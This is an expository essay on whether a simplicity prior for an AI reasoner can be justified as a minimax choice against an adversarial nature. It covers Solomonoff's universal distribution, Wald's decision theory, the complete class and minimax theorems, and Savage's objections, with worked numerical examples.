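# Justifying an AI's simplicity prior as a minimax choice against an adversarial nature

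## Priors, worst cases and the universal distribution

A prior is the set of weights that a learning agent gives its hypotheses before it has any data. When data arrive, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Bayes' theorem prescribes this update but does not determine the prior. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest description. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction, and many later proposals for ideal reasoners and ideal AI agents use one. Someone who already believes that the world is simple has an obvious reason to adopt a simplicity prior. It is less clear whether anyone else does, but one possible reason comes from treating nature as an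 opponent.

The weighting strongly favors hypotheses with short descriptions. Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi (1997), in *The Miraculous Universal Distribution*, give the example of two hypotheses whose shortest descriptions take 100 and 200 bits. The shorter one starts with about 10^30 times the weight of the longer. Data can still overturn this advantage. If the longer hypothesis correctly predicts 100 bits that the shorter one treats as coin tosses, the two have equal weight. The agent keeps both hypotheses throughout and averages their predictions by weight. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent gives these hypotheses weights of 2/3 and 1/3. It then predicts heads with probability 4/9, which matches neither hypothesis.

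An agent needs a prior, but giving every possibility equal weight doesn't work. An agent that gives equal weight to every possible history of 1,000 bits never learns anything. After 999 zeros, it still gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being zero, since two histories remain and only one of them ends in a zero. Equal weights don't exist over an infinite list of hypotheses, because the weights must sum to one, but any fixed positive weight sums to infinity and a weight of zero sums to zero. Where equal weights do exist, they depend on how one divides the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, imagine drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white ones. Equal weight for each possible number of black balls gives "all black" a probability of 1/1,001, while equal weight for each possible sequence of colours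 gives it 2^(−1000). So an agent with infinitely many hypotheses has to favour some over others, and the argument is about which ones to favour.

### Three defences of a simplicity prior

The most direct defence is that the world probably is simple. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a version that does not assume simplicity outright. It assumes only that our history is the output of a computer program whose bits were chosen at random. Each program of L bits then has probability 2^(−L), so worlds with short programs are more probable, and a prior that favours them is accurate. But nobody has grounds for thinking that a program was chosen this way. Lang's intuition is that the random program is "just a useful model".

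Another defence relies on a guarantee of successful prediction instead of a random draw. If some computable process generates the data, a predictor built on a simplicity prior makes only a finite total error in expectation, however long it runs. Lang points out that this holds even if an adversary picked the program to make prediction hard. The guarantee holds because the prior gives the true process some positive weight, and the size of that weight affects only the bound on the total error. A prior that gave most of its weight to one complicated program of a million bits, and a little to every other program, would carry the same kind of guarantee. So although the guarantee resembles a worst-case argument, it supports giving some weight to every computable world rather than favouring simple ones. It also requires the problem to be realizable, meaning that the true source of the data is among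 the agent's hypotheses.

The worst-case defence is the more ambitious claim that a simplicity prior gives the agent the smallest worst-case loss of any prior it could have used. It assumes nothing about whether the world is simple or how likely anything is, but it requires a precise definition of the worst case, which decision theory supplies.

### Loss, risk and regret

The statistician Abraham Wald built the framework in the 1940s. The basic quantity in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) is the loss a statistician suffers by making a particular decision when a particular distribution is true. The state of nature is whatever the agent does not know and cannot control, which here is the true distribution.

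For example, suppose an agent has to choose how to send a file before seeing it. In one state of nature the file has a certain pattern, and in the other it has none. Sending the file raw takes seven minutes either way. Sending it with a code built for the pattern takes one minute if the file has the pattern and ten if it doesn't, because the code makes a patternless file longer.

| Loss in minutes | Patterned file | Patternless file | Largest loss | Largest regret |
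|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the pattern code | 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Send raw | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss when a given state holds. The expectation averages over any chance in the data or in the agent's own choices. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two options has a risk of 4 on a patterned file and 8.5 on a patternless one.

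Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, sets out the standard ways to choose a rule by its risks. An agent with a prior uses it to average each rule's risk over the states, then picks a rule with the smallest average, called a Bayes rule. In the example, the pattern code is the Bayes rule whenever the prior gives the pattern a probability above one third. An agent without a prior can pick the rule whose largest risk is smallest, called the minimax rule. Here that rule is to send the file raw, because even a small probability of using the code raises the risk on a patternless file above seven minutes.

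Kempthorne presents the problem as a game in which nature picks the state, possibly at random, and gains whatever the agent loses. If nature must first choose a prior, which the agent sees and answers with a Bayes rule, nature's best choice is the least favourable prior, the one that makes the best rule's average risk as high as possible. When there are finitely many states and options and both sides may randomise, the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior. (Wald's complete class theorem connects priors to a much wider set of good rules.) The rest of the subject depends on this link between minimax rules and priors, because it allows a prior to be derived from a worst-case argument. The agent need not believe that prior, which describes what an opponent would do.

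In the file example, though, the minimax argument leads to a useless prior. Every prior that gives the pattern a probability of at most 1/3 is least favourable, including the prior that rules the pattern out. An agent that minimises its worst-case total loss never bets on regularity.

The minimax choice changes if the agent minimises worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss. Regret is the loss beyond what a named comparator would have suffered, here an agent that knows the state. Sending a patterned file raw has a regret of six minutes, and using the code on a patternless file has a regret of three. An agent that uses the code with probability 2/3 has an expected regret of two minutes in either state, and no rule has a smaller worst case. The least favourable prior now gives the pattern a probability of 1/3. The files and options are the same as before, but the agent now bets on the pattern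 two-thirds of the time instead of ignoring it.

### Description length and the distribution m

The usual measure of simplicity is program length. It is defined relative to a universal computer, one that can imitate any other when given a suitable translation program. The prefix Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes this computer print x and stop. A program is self-delimiting if the computer can tell from the program itself where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, states the theorem that keeps the definition from being arbitrary, which is that switching to another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. How much that constant matters is disputed.

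The prior would not exist without the self-delimiting condition. Solomonoff's original scheme lacked it, and Kirchherr and colleagues explain how this almost made the idea fail. If programs are unrestricted, some string of every length n has a description of only about log n bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). That string would get a probability of about 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite. Leonid Levin fixed this by admitting only self-delimiting programs, a solution Gregory Chaitin also found. Each such program corresponds to a slice of the interval from 0 to 1. The program 0 takes the left half, the program 10 takes the third quarter, and a program of L bits takes a slice of width 2^(−L). Since no program is the beginning of another, the slices never overlap, and their widths sum to at most one.

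A program that prints a string of 1,000 zeros needs only the number 1,000 and an instruction to print that many zeros. Li and Vitanyi (1992) estimate in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that the number n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits in self-delimiting form. For n = 1,000 that is about 17 bits, plus a constant for the instruction. The shortest way to describe a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses is almost certainly to write it out. At most 2^990 self-delimiting programs have 990 bits or fewer, and there are 2^1000 strings of this length, so at most one string in 1,024 has a program that saves ten bits or more. The coin gives both strings the same probability, 2^(−1000), but a distribution proportional to 2^(−K(x)) gives the zeros something like 2^(−17) and the typical record no more than about 2^(−1000), up to constant factors.

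The universal distribution m is, strictly speaking, a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities may sum to less than one. It is also lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can produce increasing approximations that converge to m(x) but has no general way to tell how far each one is from m(x). There are three natural ways to define m.

- Shortest program: set m(x) equal to 2^(−K(x)).
- Coin tosses: feed the universal computer with tosses of a fair coin, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops. Every program for x contributes 2^(−length), long programs included. The probability missing from the total is the chance that the computer never stops.
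- Largest semimeasure: let m be a lower semicomputable semimeasure that is at least a fixed positive fraction of every other one, on all strings. The fraction may differ from one rival to the next.

Levin proved that 2^(−K(x)), the coin-toss probability of x and the largest lower semicomputable semimeasure agree within a constant factor. Li and Vitanyi write that people take this kind of coincidence as evidence that a concept is fundamental. Two steps of the proof are short. The coin-toss probability is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for x contributes to it. It is also lower semicomputable, so the largest such semimeasure is at least a constant times the coin-toss probability.

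The remaining step, from the largest semimeasure back down to 2^(−K(x)), is the coding theorem, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits to Levin, with independent work by Chaitin. Gács's proof constructs a code. A computer calculates increasing approximations to m(x) for all strings at once. Each time the approximation for some x passes another power of one half, the computer gives x a new slice of the unit interval, half as wide as that power. Each new slice for x is twice as wide as the one before, so the slices for x together take up less than m(x), and the slices for all strings fit in the interval. The widest slice contains a program for x at most four bits longer than −log m(x), and translation to the reference computer adds only a constant. So even when many long programs make a string probable, it also has a short program.

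### Domination

The property behind the largest-semimeasure definition is called domination. With the size of the fraction filled in, it reads:

m(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(P)) · P(x)

This holds for every string x and every lower semicomputable semimeasure P. K(P) is the length of the shortest program that approximates P from below, and c is a positive constant that depends on neither x nor P.

The proof takes a weighted sum of all the candidates for P. It starts with a list of every program that might approximate a semimeasure from below. Some of these programs produce totals above one, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Gács therefore modifies each program so that it accepts a new approximation only if the total is still at most one, and otherwise keeps the old one. This leaves genuine semimeasures unchanged and turns the other outputs into semimeasures. The proof then adds up the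 results, giving program p the weight m(p). The sum is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so m is at least a constant times the sum, and therefore at least a constant times any one of its terms. The term for P is 2^(−K(P)) · P(x), up to a constant.

Suppose the computer's input is a series of coin tosses. With probability 2^(−K(P)), the first tosses spell out the shortest program for P, and the computer then uses the remaining tosses to simulate P.

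As a ratio, the guarantee looks feeble. If P has a program of 100 bits, m need only have 2^(−100) of P's probability. On a logarithmic scale it looks much better:

−log m(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P) + constant

A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. So an agent that uses m loses at most about 100 bits more than an agent that knew P from the start. This bound is the same whether the string has a thousand bits or a billion, and it holds for each string separately, not just on average. In the terms of the file example, it is a bound on regret with P as the comparator.

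The construction works with any positive computable weights that sum to at most one, so it supports a preference for simplicity less than it may seem to. If the programs are listed in any computable order and the kth gets weight 1/(k(k+1)), the sum still dominates every P, so it is within a constant factor of m. It makes strings of zeros far more probable than typical coin records, even though the weights were not chosen to favour short hypotheses. Domination thus explains why simple data get a high probability under any mixture this broad, but a worst-case defence needs a separate argument that simple hypotheses deserve larger weights.

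### From strings to sequences

An agent that learns as it goes needs predictions for a sequence that keeps growing, and for this the definitions shift slightly. A semimeasure ν for binary sequences gives each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. It must satisfy ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), where any shortfall is the chance that the sequence stops at x. The universal mixture ξ, in the form that Rathmanner and Hutter use, is the weighted sum of all the lower semicomputable ones:

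ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

After seeing x, the agent predicts a one with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Since ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, it is at least as large as each term, so ξ dominates each ν in the sum: ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

The mixture also has a coin-toss version, which is the probability that a universal machine reading random bits, and possibly printing forever, produces output that begins with x. This probability agrees with ξ within a constant factor. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* credits the definition to Solomonoff and the proof of its universality to Levin. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that Gács showed the exact match between probability and shortest program fails for sequences.

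Gács gives the example of a sequence in which digits of π alternate with random digits. The mixture's predictions converge to 0.1 for each digit at the random places and to certainty at the others, although the agent was never told about π or the alternation. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, a translation of a 1971 dissertation, considers a long run of zeros. After n zeros, the probability of a one is typically around 1/n, to within a factor of order log² n. Applied to 10,000 years of sunrises, this would put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at roughly 1 in 3,650,000, but Levin adds that this holds only for someone who knew nothing else about the Sun.

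Levin also remarks that no computable measure dominates all the others, which is one reason for introducing semicomputable ones. A diagonal argument shows why. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability, up to a small approximation error. The predictor then gives the first n bits a probability of about 2^(−n) at most. But the sequence is itself computable, so some computable measure gives it probability one. The ratio between the two probabilities grows at least roughly as fast as 2^n, so no constant factor can bound it.

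### Four questions for a minimax defence

"Best in the worst case" means nothing definite until someone fixes the terms of the game. Four questions fix them.

1. What may nature choose from? Domination covers lower semicomputable sources. An opponent free to pick any sequence at all can play the less likely bit against every predictor, computable or not. Under log loss, no prior then has a better guarantee than the fair coin's one bit per step.

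2. Which loss counts? Log loss turns a constant factor in probability into a constant number of bits, which hardly matters over a long run. Other losses are less forgiving. For an agent that can make one irreversible mistake early on, the constant may be all that matters.

3. What is the comparator? The agent with the file sent it raw when only its own minutes counted, and mostly used the pattern code when the standard was an agent that knew the state. Other comparators are possible, such as the true source of the data or the best predictor in some chosen class.

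4. Which rules may the agent use? Without a coin to toss, the smallest worst-case regret in the file example is three minutes instead of two. Computability is a harsher limit. The distributions m and ξ are not computable, so a proof that one of them is optimal concerns a rule that no actual agent can follow exactly, and an agent confined to computable rules loses domination altogether.

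## Wald's game against nature, 1939 to 1950

Abraham Wald, the founder of decision theory, gave these questions broad answers. In his framework, nature may pick any state from a fixed set, the loss may be any function of the state and the action, there is no comparator, and the agent may use any rule, including a randomized one. Two theorems connect worst cases to priors. The complete class theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, an agent loses nothing by considering only Bayes rules. The minimax theorem links the minimax rule to the least favourable prior, as already mentioned.

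Wald was a geometer who had turned to economics to find paid work in Vienna. He lost that job in 1938, when Austria came under Nazi rule, and emigrated to the United States. Statistics at the time had separate theories for estimating unknown quantities and testing hypotheses. In 1939 Wald published a paper that treated both as the problem of choosing an action under uncertainty, with losses for mistakes. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds the main concepts of decision theory in that paper, including risk, admissibility, Bayes rules and minimax rules, though not always under those names. Freeman, in *Wald, Abraham*, says the paper also contained the least favourable prior, and reports disagreement about how much the minimax idea drew on a 1928 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. The game was explicit by 1949, when Wald began a paper with theorems about two-player zero-sum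 games and then applied them to statistics. He published a book with the same title in 1950, the year he died in a plane crash.

The game between nature and the agent is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. When nature picks its state at random, the probabilities it uses are mathematically a prior, so a prior has a place in the theory even if the true state is not random. A state can be more than a single unknown number. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* takes nature's strategies to be random processes, and a sequence predictor's hypotheses are random processes too.

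### Two states and one observation

Suppose the state is either A or B. The agent sees one binary observation, which is 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and then guesses the state. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Without randomizing, the agent has four rules to choose from.

| Rule | Risk in A | Risk in B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
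| Always guess B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the observation (A after 1, B after 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Do the opposite (B after 1, A after 0) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each rule is a point on a graph with the risk in A on one axis and the risk in B on the other. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two rules, its risks lie on the straight line between their points. The points for all possible rules therefore form a convex region, meaning one that contains the line between any two of its points. This region is called the risk set. The admissible rules lie on its lower left edge, which runs from (0, 1) through (0.2, 0.3) to (1, 0).

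If a prior gives A a weight of p, a rule's average risk is p times its risk in A plus (1 − p) times its risk in B. Rules with equal average risk lie on a straight line on this graph, and p sets the line's direction. If we slide the line toward lower risk until it is about to leave the risk set, any rule it still touches is a Bayes rule. When p is between 3/11 and 7/9, the Bayes rule is to follow the observation. Below 3/11 the agent always guesses B, and above 7/9 it always guesses A.

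### The complete class theorem

The theorem reverses this procedure, going from an admissible rule to a prior for it. With finitely many states, such a prior always exists.

The proof uses the same picture in as many dimensions as there are states. Let s be the list of the admissible rule's risks, one for each state. Now consider every list of risks that is lower than s in all states. No rule achieves any of these lists, since a rule that did would beat the admissible one. The unachievable lists form a convex set, the risk set is also convex, and the two do not overlap. A theorem of geometry guarantees a flat boundary between two such sets, which is a line for two states, a plane for three and a hyperplane in general. In symbols, there are numbers v₁, …, vₖ, not all zero, and a constant c such that:

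v₁z₁ + … + vₖzₖ ≥ c for every achievable list z

v₁x₁ + … + vₖxₖ ≤ c for every list x below s

None of the v's can be negative, because the lists below s extend downward without limit in every coordinate, and a negative v would make the second sum exceed c for some of them. Dividing the v's by their total gives nonnegative weights that sum to one, which is a prior. Some lists below s are arbitrarily close to s, so the weighted sum for s is also at most c. No achievable list has a smaller weighted sum, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for this prior. Chaganty (1986) notes in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* that this result needs no assumption about the risk set, as long as there are finitely many states.

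The name "complete class" refers to a stronger claim, that for every rule outside the class of Bayes rules, some Bayes rule beats it. This claim can fail even with one state. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, describe an agent that picks a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount. Halving the number always reduces the loss, so no rule is admissible or Bayes. Chaganty excludes such cases by requiring the risk set to have a lower edge and contain it. A problem with finitely many states, actions and observations always meets this condition.

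Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive weight, because any rule that beat it would have a lower average risk, and a Bayes rule already has the lowest. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. An agent certain of state A may be indifferent between two rules that do equally well in A, even if one is much worse in B.

For two states and two possible guesses, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the admissible rules exactly. In the version that Hult proves in a set of lecture notes, the agent divides the probability of its data under A by their probability under B and guesses A if the ratio is above a threshold. (It may toss a coin if the two are equal.) A Bayes rule has the threshold

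(weight of B × cost of an error in B) / (weight of A × cost of an error in A)

Weights and losses affect an agent's guesses only through their products. Multiplying the odds of A by four therefore changes the guesses in the same way as making errors in A four times as bad. An observer who sees only the guesses cannot tell whether the agent considers A probable or considers mistakes in A serious.

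### The minimax theorem and a test

Either player can move first. If nature sees the agent's rule before choosing, it picks the state in which that rule does worst. If the agent sees nature's prior before choosing, it answers with a Bayes rule. The agent does at least as well when it moves second. The minimax theorem shows that if there are finitely many states, losses are bounded below and the agent can randomise, then the order makes no difference and a least favourable prior exists.

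Hult's proof again separates two convex sets. For each number s, the lists in which no risk exceeds s form a convex set. As s increases, this set first reaches the risk set at a level s₀. This level is the minimax risk, because the agent can keep its risk in every state at or arbitrarily close to s₀, but no lower. A hyperplane separates the risk set from the lists with all risks below s₀, and its coefficients again give a prior. Under this prior, every rule has an average risk of at least s₀. The prior is least favourable because nature cannot force a higher average with any other; the agent could respond with a rule that holds its risk to about s₀ in every state. If the risk set contains its lower edge, some rule attains s₀ exactly, and that rule is Bayes for this prior.

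Chaganty shows that losses need not have a lower limit as long as the risk set has a lower edge. In a two-state example, the agent can choose any pair of risks that add up to zero or more. The minimax risk is zero, and the least favourable prior gives each state a weight of 1/2. But if the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, the agent can lower its average risk without limit by trading risk in one state for risk in the other, so this prior has no Bayes rule.

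Checking a proposed solution is easier than finding one. By Hult's test, a Bayes rule is minimax and its prior is least favourable if the rule's risk in every state is at most its average risk under that prior. Let r be that average. Any other rule averages at least r under the same prior, so its risk must be at least r in some state. If nature chose a different prior, the agent could keep using the original rule and have an average risk of at most r.

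In the example, following the observation has a risk of 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B. If the agent instead guesses B with probability 1/11 after a 1, its risk is 3/11, or about 0.273, in both states. Suppose A has a prior weight of 3/11. After a 1, the two states are equally probable, because 3/11 × 0.8 equals 8/11 × 0.3, so the agent may guess either. After a 0, B is more probable. The randomised rule is therefore Bayes, and it passes the test because its risk in each state equals its average risk. Without randomising, the lowest worst-case risk the agent could achieve is 0.3.

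### Changing the stakes

Suppose the loss from an error in state A is now 4 instead of 1. Following the observation has a risk of 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, so the agent needs to guard against A instead. It guesses A after every 1 and after a third of the 0s, which brings the risk to 8/15 in both states. The least favourable prior now gives A a weight of 7/15. With that weight, both guesses have the same expected loss after a 0, since 7/15 × 0.2 × 4 equals 8/15 × 0.7.

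| Cost of an error in A | Minimax risk | Least favourable weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | anything from 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 | 7/15 ≈ 0.47 |
| 100 | 200/207 ≈ 0.97 | 7/207 ≈ 0.03 |

The weight on A doesn't simply rise with the loss from an error in A. When that loss is 100, the agent guesses A almost every time, so nature does better by choosing B. The states and the probabilities they give the observation are the same in every row, so neither state has become simpler or more plausible. The least favourable prior describes what would hurt this agent in this problem. People have disputed since 1951 whether an agent should tune its behaviour to an opponent that chooses this prior.

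The least favourable prior can also depend on the length of the experiment. Kempthorne considers an agent that tosses a coin n times and estimates its probability θ of landing heads. If the loss is the squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), the least favourable prior is uniform from 0 to 1 for every n. If the loss is the plain squared error, it is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2. This is uniform for four tosses, with a standard deviation of about 0.29, but for 100 tosses it peaks at 1/2 and has a standard deviation of about 0.15. An agent planning 100 tosses would thus start with a different prior from one planning four tosses of the same coin, which makes it hard to read the prior as an opinion about the coin.

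### What fails with infinitely many states

Wald's early proofs required the set of states to be compact, which roughly means that every infinite sequence of states has a subsequence that converges to a state in the set. The set of normal distributions with variance 1 is not compact, because their means can be arbitrarily large. Wald pointed out that one can usually restore compactness by bounding the mean, which he considered acceptable in practice but unsatisfying in theory. The early proofs also required the loss to vary continuously with the state. This rules out testing whether a mean is exactly zero with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The 1949 paper dropped the continuity condition and weakened or removed the compactness condition.

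Without compactness, however, an admissible rule need not be Bayes. Suppose the agent sees one measurement x from a normal distribution with variance 1, and must estimate the mean under squared error. The obvious estimate is x itself, which has a risk of 1 whatever the mean is. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance k, the Bayes estimate is kx/(k + 1) and its average risk is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.99 when k is 99. Kempthorne proves a variant of the test in which a rule is minimax if the best average risks for some sequence of priors approach the rule's largest risk. The estimate x passes this test, so it is minimax. But nature has no least favourable prior, because no single prior raises the agent's best average risk to 1. The estimate x is also admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

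An infinite list of separate hypotheses causes the same trouble. Suppose nature picks a positive whole number and the agent has to guess it without any data, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. If nature gives equal weight to the numbers from 1 to N, the agent's best average risk is 1 − 1/N. Nature can always increase this risk by raising N, but it can't give equal weight to all the positive whole numbers, so it has no best prior. The minimax criterion doesn't help the agent choose a rule, because every guessing rule has risks that equal 1 or come arbitrarily close to it, which makes every rule minimax. The game shows that a worst-case argument over infinitely many hypotheses needs more than Wald's basic setup, though better results may be possible for other losses or for agents that see data (later complete class theorems cover some predictors of sequences).

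Statisticians tried several ways to restore the link between admissible rules and priors. Wald enlarged the class of Bayes rules to include any rule that comes within any chosen margin of the best average risk under some prior, where the prior may depend on the margin. Others used limits of Bayes rules. Another approach allows improper priors, whose weights sum to infinity. For example, equal weight along the whole number line makes x the best estimate of a normal mean. Duanmu and Roy recount that these repairs still need technical conditions and that a limit of Bayes rules can be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for estimating several normal means at once. Improper priors also lead to paradoxes in which an agent's probabilities given each possible observation conflict with its probabilities before the observation.

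Duanmu and Roy's own repair keeps priors that sum to one but extends the real numbers. Nonstandard analysis adds infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, and infinitely large numbers. It also supplies "hyperfinite" sets, which can contain every ordinary state and still obey the same basic laws as finite sets, so the separating hyperplane argument works again. In the example of the normal mean, if the prior's variance k is infinitely large, the average risk of the estimate x exceeds the lowest possible by 1/(k + 1), which is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy prove more generally that, among rules with finite risk, a rule comes within an infinitesimal of the best average risk under some nonstandard prior exactly when no other rule improves on it by a fixed positive amount in every state. They also derive a result in ordinary mathematics. If the states form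 a compact space and risks are continuous, the rules that cannot be improved on in this way are exactly the Bayes rules.

Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) prove in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes, compared with all ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. The set of rules must be convex, but the theorem needs no compactness or continuity. The proof compares the admissible rule with finitely many rivals at a time. Finitely many states are enough to show that none of those rivals beats it, so the finite theorem supplies an ordinary prior for each comparison. Saturation, a property of nonstandard models, then provides one prior that works for all the comparisons. The construction does not require smaller weights for hypotheses with longer descriptions.

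### From admissibility to Bayesianism

abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the theorem the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. A more familiar justification is the Dutch book argument, in which someone exploits an agent with inconsistent probabilities by selling it bets that together lose for certain. abramdemski objects that an agent's problem is rarely a hypothetical bookmaker, and that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it. The complete class theorem instead points to a rule that would serve the agent better.

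The post's example has two states and four actions, one of which is worse than every other. Of the remaining three, one is worth 1 in the first state and 10 in the second, another is worth 10 and 1, and a safe one is worth 2 in both. The safe action is not the best choice under any prior. An agent that prefers it out of caution could instead toss a fair coin to choose between the other two and expect 5.5 in either state. The agent can see that the coin is better without accepting a prior or any opinion about the states.

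The argument depends on that coin. Without it, the safe action would be admissible but not Bayes. Counting each outcome of the coin as part of the state does not help, because the coin toss then yields only 1 in some states and no longer beats a sure 2. The agent must already have some way of averaging over coin tosses. abramdemski sketches how to derive this from further axioms about preferences, so the theorem does not provide a foundation from admissibility alone.

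The post also slightly overstates the theorem by describing a rule as admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior. It proves only that admissible rules are Bayes, and the reverse can fail when the prior gives a state zero weight. An earlier version went further and tied admissibility to priors with no zero weights. A commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample in which an agent states a probability for heads and its loss is the squared error. Always answering zero is admissible, since every other answer does worse if the coin lands tails, but it is Bayes only for a prior that gives heads zero weight. abramdemski conceded the point and suspected that the claim might still hold for finitely many actions. It does hold if the states and observations are also finite, because the risk set then has finitely many corners and flat faces.

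In another reply, jessicata questioned what the theorem establishes about reasoning. Weights that make a choice optimal may rationalise the choice without having produced it. abramdemski largely agreed. The minimax agent in the earlier example fits this description. It finds its rule by equalising its risks, and anyone can then infer a prior of 3/11 on A from that rule. When the loss from an error changes, the agent finds another rule and the inferred prior becomes 7/15. A Bayesian would have kept the same prior and changed only the rule.

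But admissibility is more demanding when it applies to several decisions together. Suppose the agent guesses the same state twice, once with each set of losses and with a fresh observation each time. If it solves each problem separately by minimax, its total risk is 3/11 + 8/15, or about 0.806, in either state. No single prior makes both rules optimal, so the complete class theorem implies that another plan dominates the combination. For example, the agent could follow the observation in the first problem and, in the second, guess A after every 1 and with probability 4/15 after a 0. Its total risk is then about 0.787 in either state, and the plan is Bayes for a prior of 7/15 on A. So an agent that wants an admissible plan for all its decisions has to act as if it had one prior throughout, however it arrives at the plan.

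The theorem leaves the choice of prior open. In the replies to the post, cousin_it describes a parallel result about merging two agents with different goals, where any merger that wastes nothing maximises some weighted sum of the goals, and adds that the theory "sheds no light on choosing" the weights. abramdemski likewise claims only that the theorem supports "some" prior, and says that other considerations push realistic agents toward priors that are as spread out as possible. The proofs use only the risk of each rule in each state. If A has a short description and B a long one, swapping the two descriptions leaves every risk in the tables unchanged. For any finite list of hypotheses, a prior that gives the most weight to the longest descriptions leads to admissible rules just as a simplicity prior does, provided that no hypothesis has zero weight.

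## Objections to minimax and the unrestricted adversary, from 1951

Admissibility leaves the choice of prior open, so defending a particular prior requires a stronger criterion. The minimax rule is one, and it often comes with a least favourable prior, but it treats nature as an enemy. Wald acknowledged in 1950 that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the agent's risk (quoted in Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if nature did, since the agent doesn't know what nature has chosen.

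### Loss and regret

Suppose an agent can either gamble or play safe, with the following losses.

| | Good state | Bad state | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Play safe | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

An agent that minimises its worst-case loss plays safe. It gives up 9.9 in the good state to save 0.1 in the bad one, which pays off on average only if the bad state has a probability above 0.99. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret gambles. (If it can randomise, it gambles with probability 0.99, and its expected regret is then 0.099 in either state.)

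The statistician Leonard Savage argued for regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book. He complained that Wald had not distinguished regret from plain loss and that nobody had seriously justified minimising the worst case of plain loss. The two criteria agree only in special cases, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people still sometimes confuse them.

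Savage's most serious objection was that an agent guarding against the largest loss may have no use for evidence. A puzzle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) shows how this can happen. Three coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The agent must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. It may first inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Whatever it guesses, it also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

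The tax and bonus don't affect regret, because the agent can't influence them. Savage shows that the minimax regret agent inspects a coin at random and guesses that the odd coin is of the other type. It is wrong a third of the time, so its expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. Without inspecting, the lowest expected regret it could guarantee is 4. An agent that minimises its worst-case loss considers only the tax. It guesses "penny" without looking, which limits its loss to 10. It would refuse to pay the fee even if the inspection always revealed the answer, because paying would raise its worst-case loss to 11.

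Minimising worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss does not always avoid Savage's objection. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which the objection applies to an agent that minimises worst-case regret but not to one that minimises worst-case loss.

In the 1951 review, Savage argued that individuals don't need the minimax regret rule, since they have their own probabilities, and defended it instead as a rule for groups. If the members disagree about the probabilities, the rule finds a compromise that goes against any member's opinion as little as possible. Savage later gave up this defense too. Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and Savage's preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the period.

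### Four criteria for an agent without probabilities

By the early 1950s there were four main proposals for choosing an act without probabilities for the states. The oldest, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every state equal weight and minimises the average loss. Wald's minimises the largest loss, and Savage's the largest regret. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, with the agent choosing the weight (*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, 2020). In a standard example with four states, each criterion recommends a different act.

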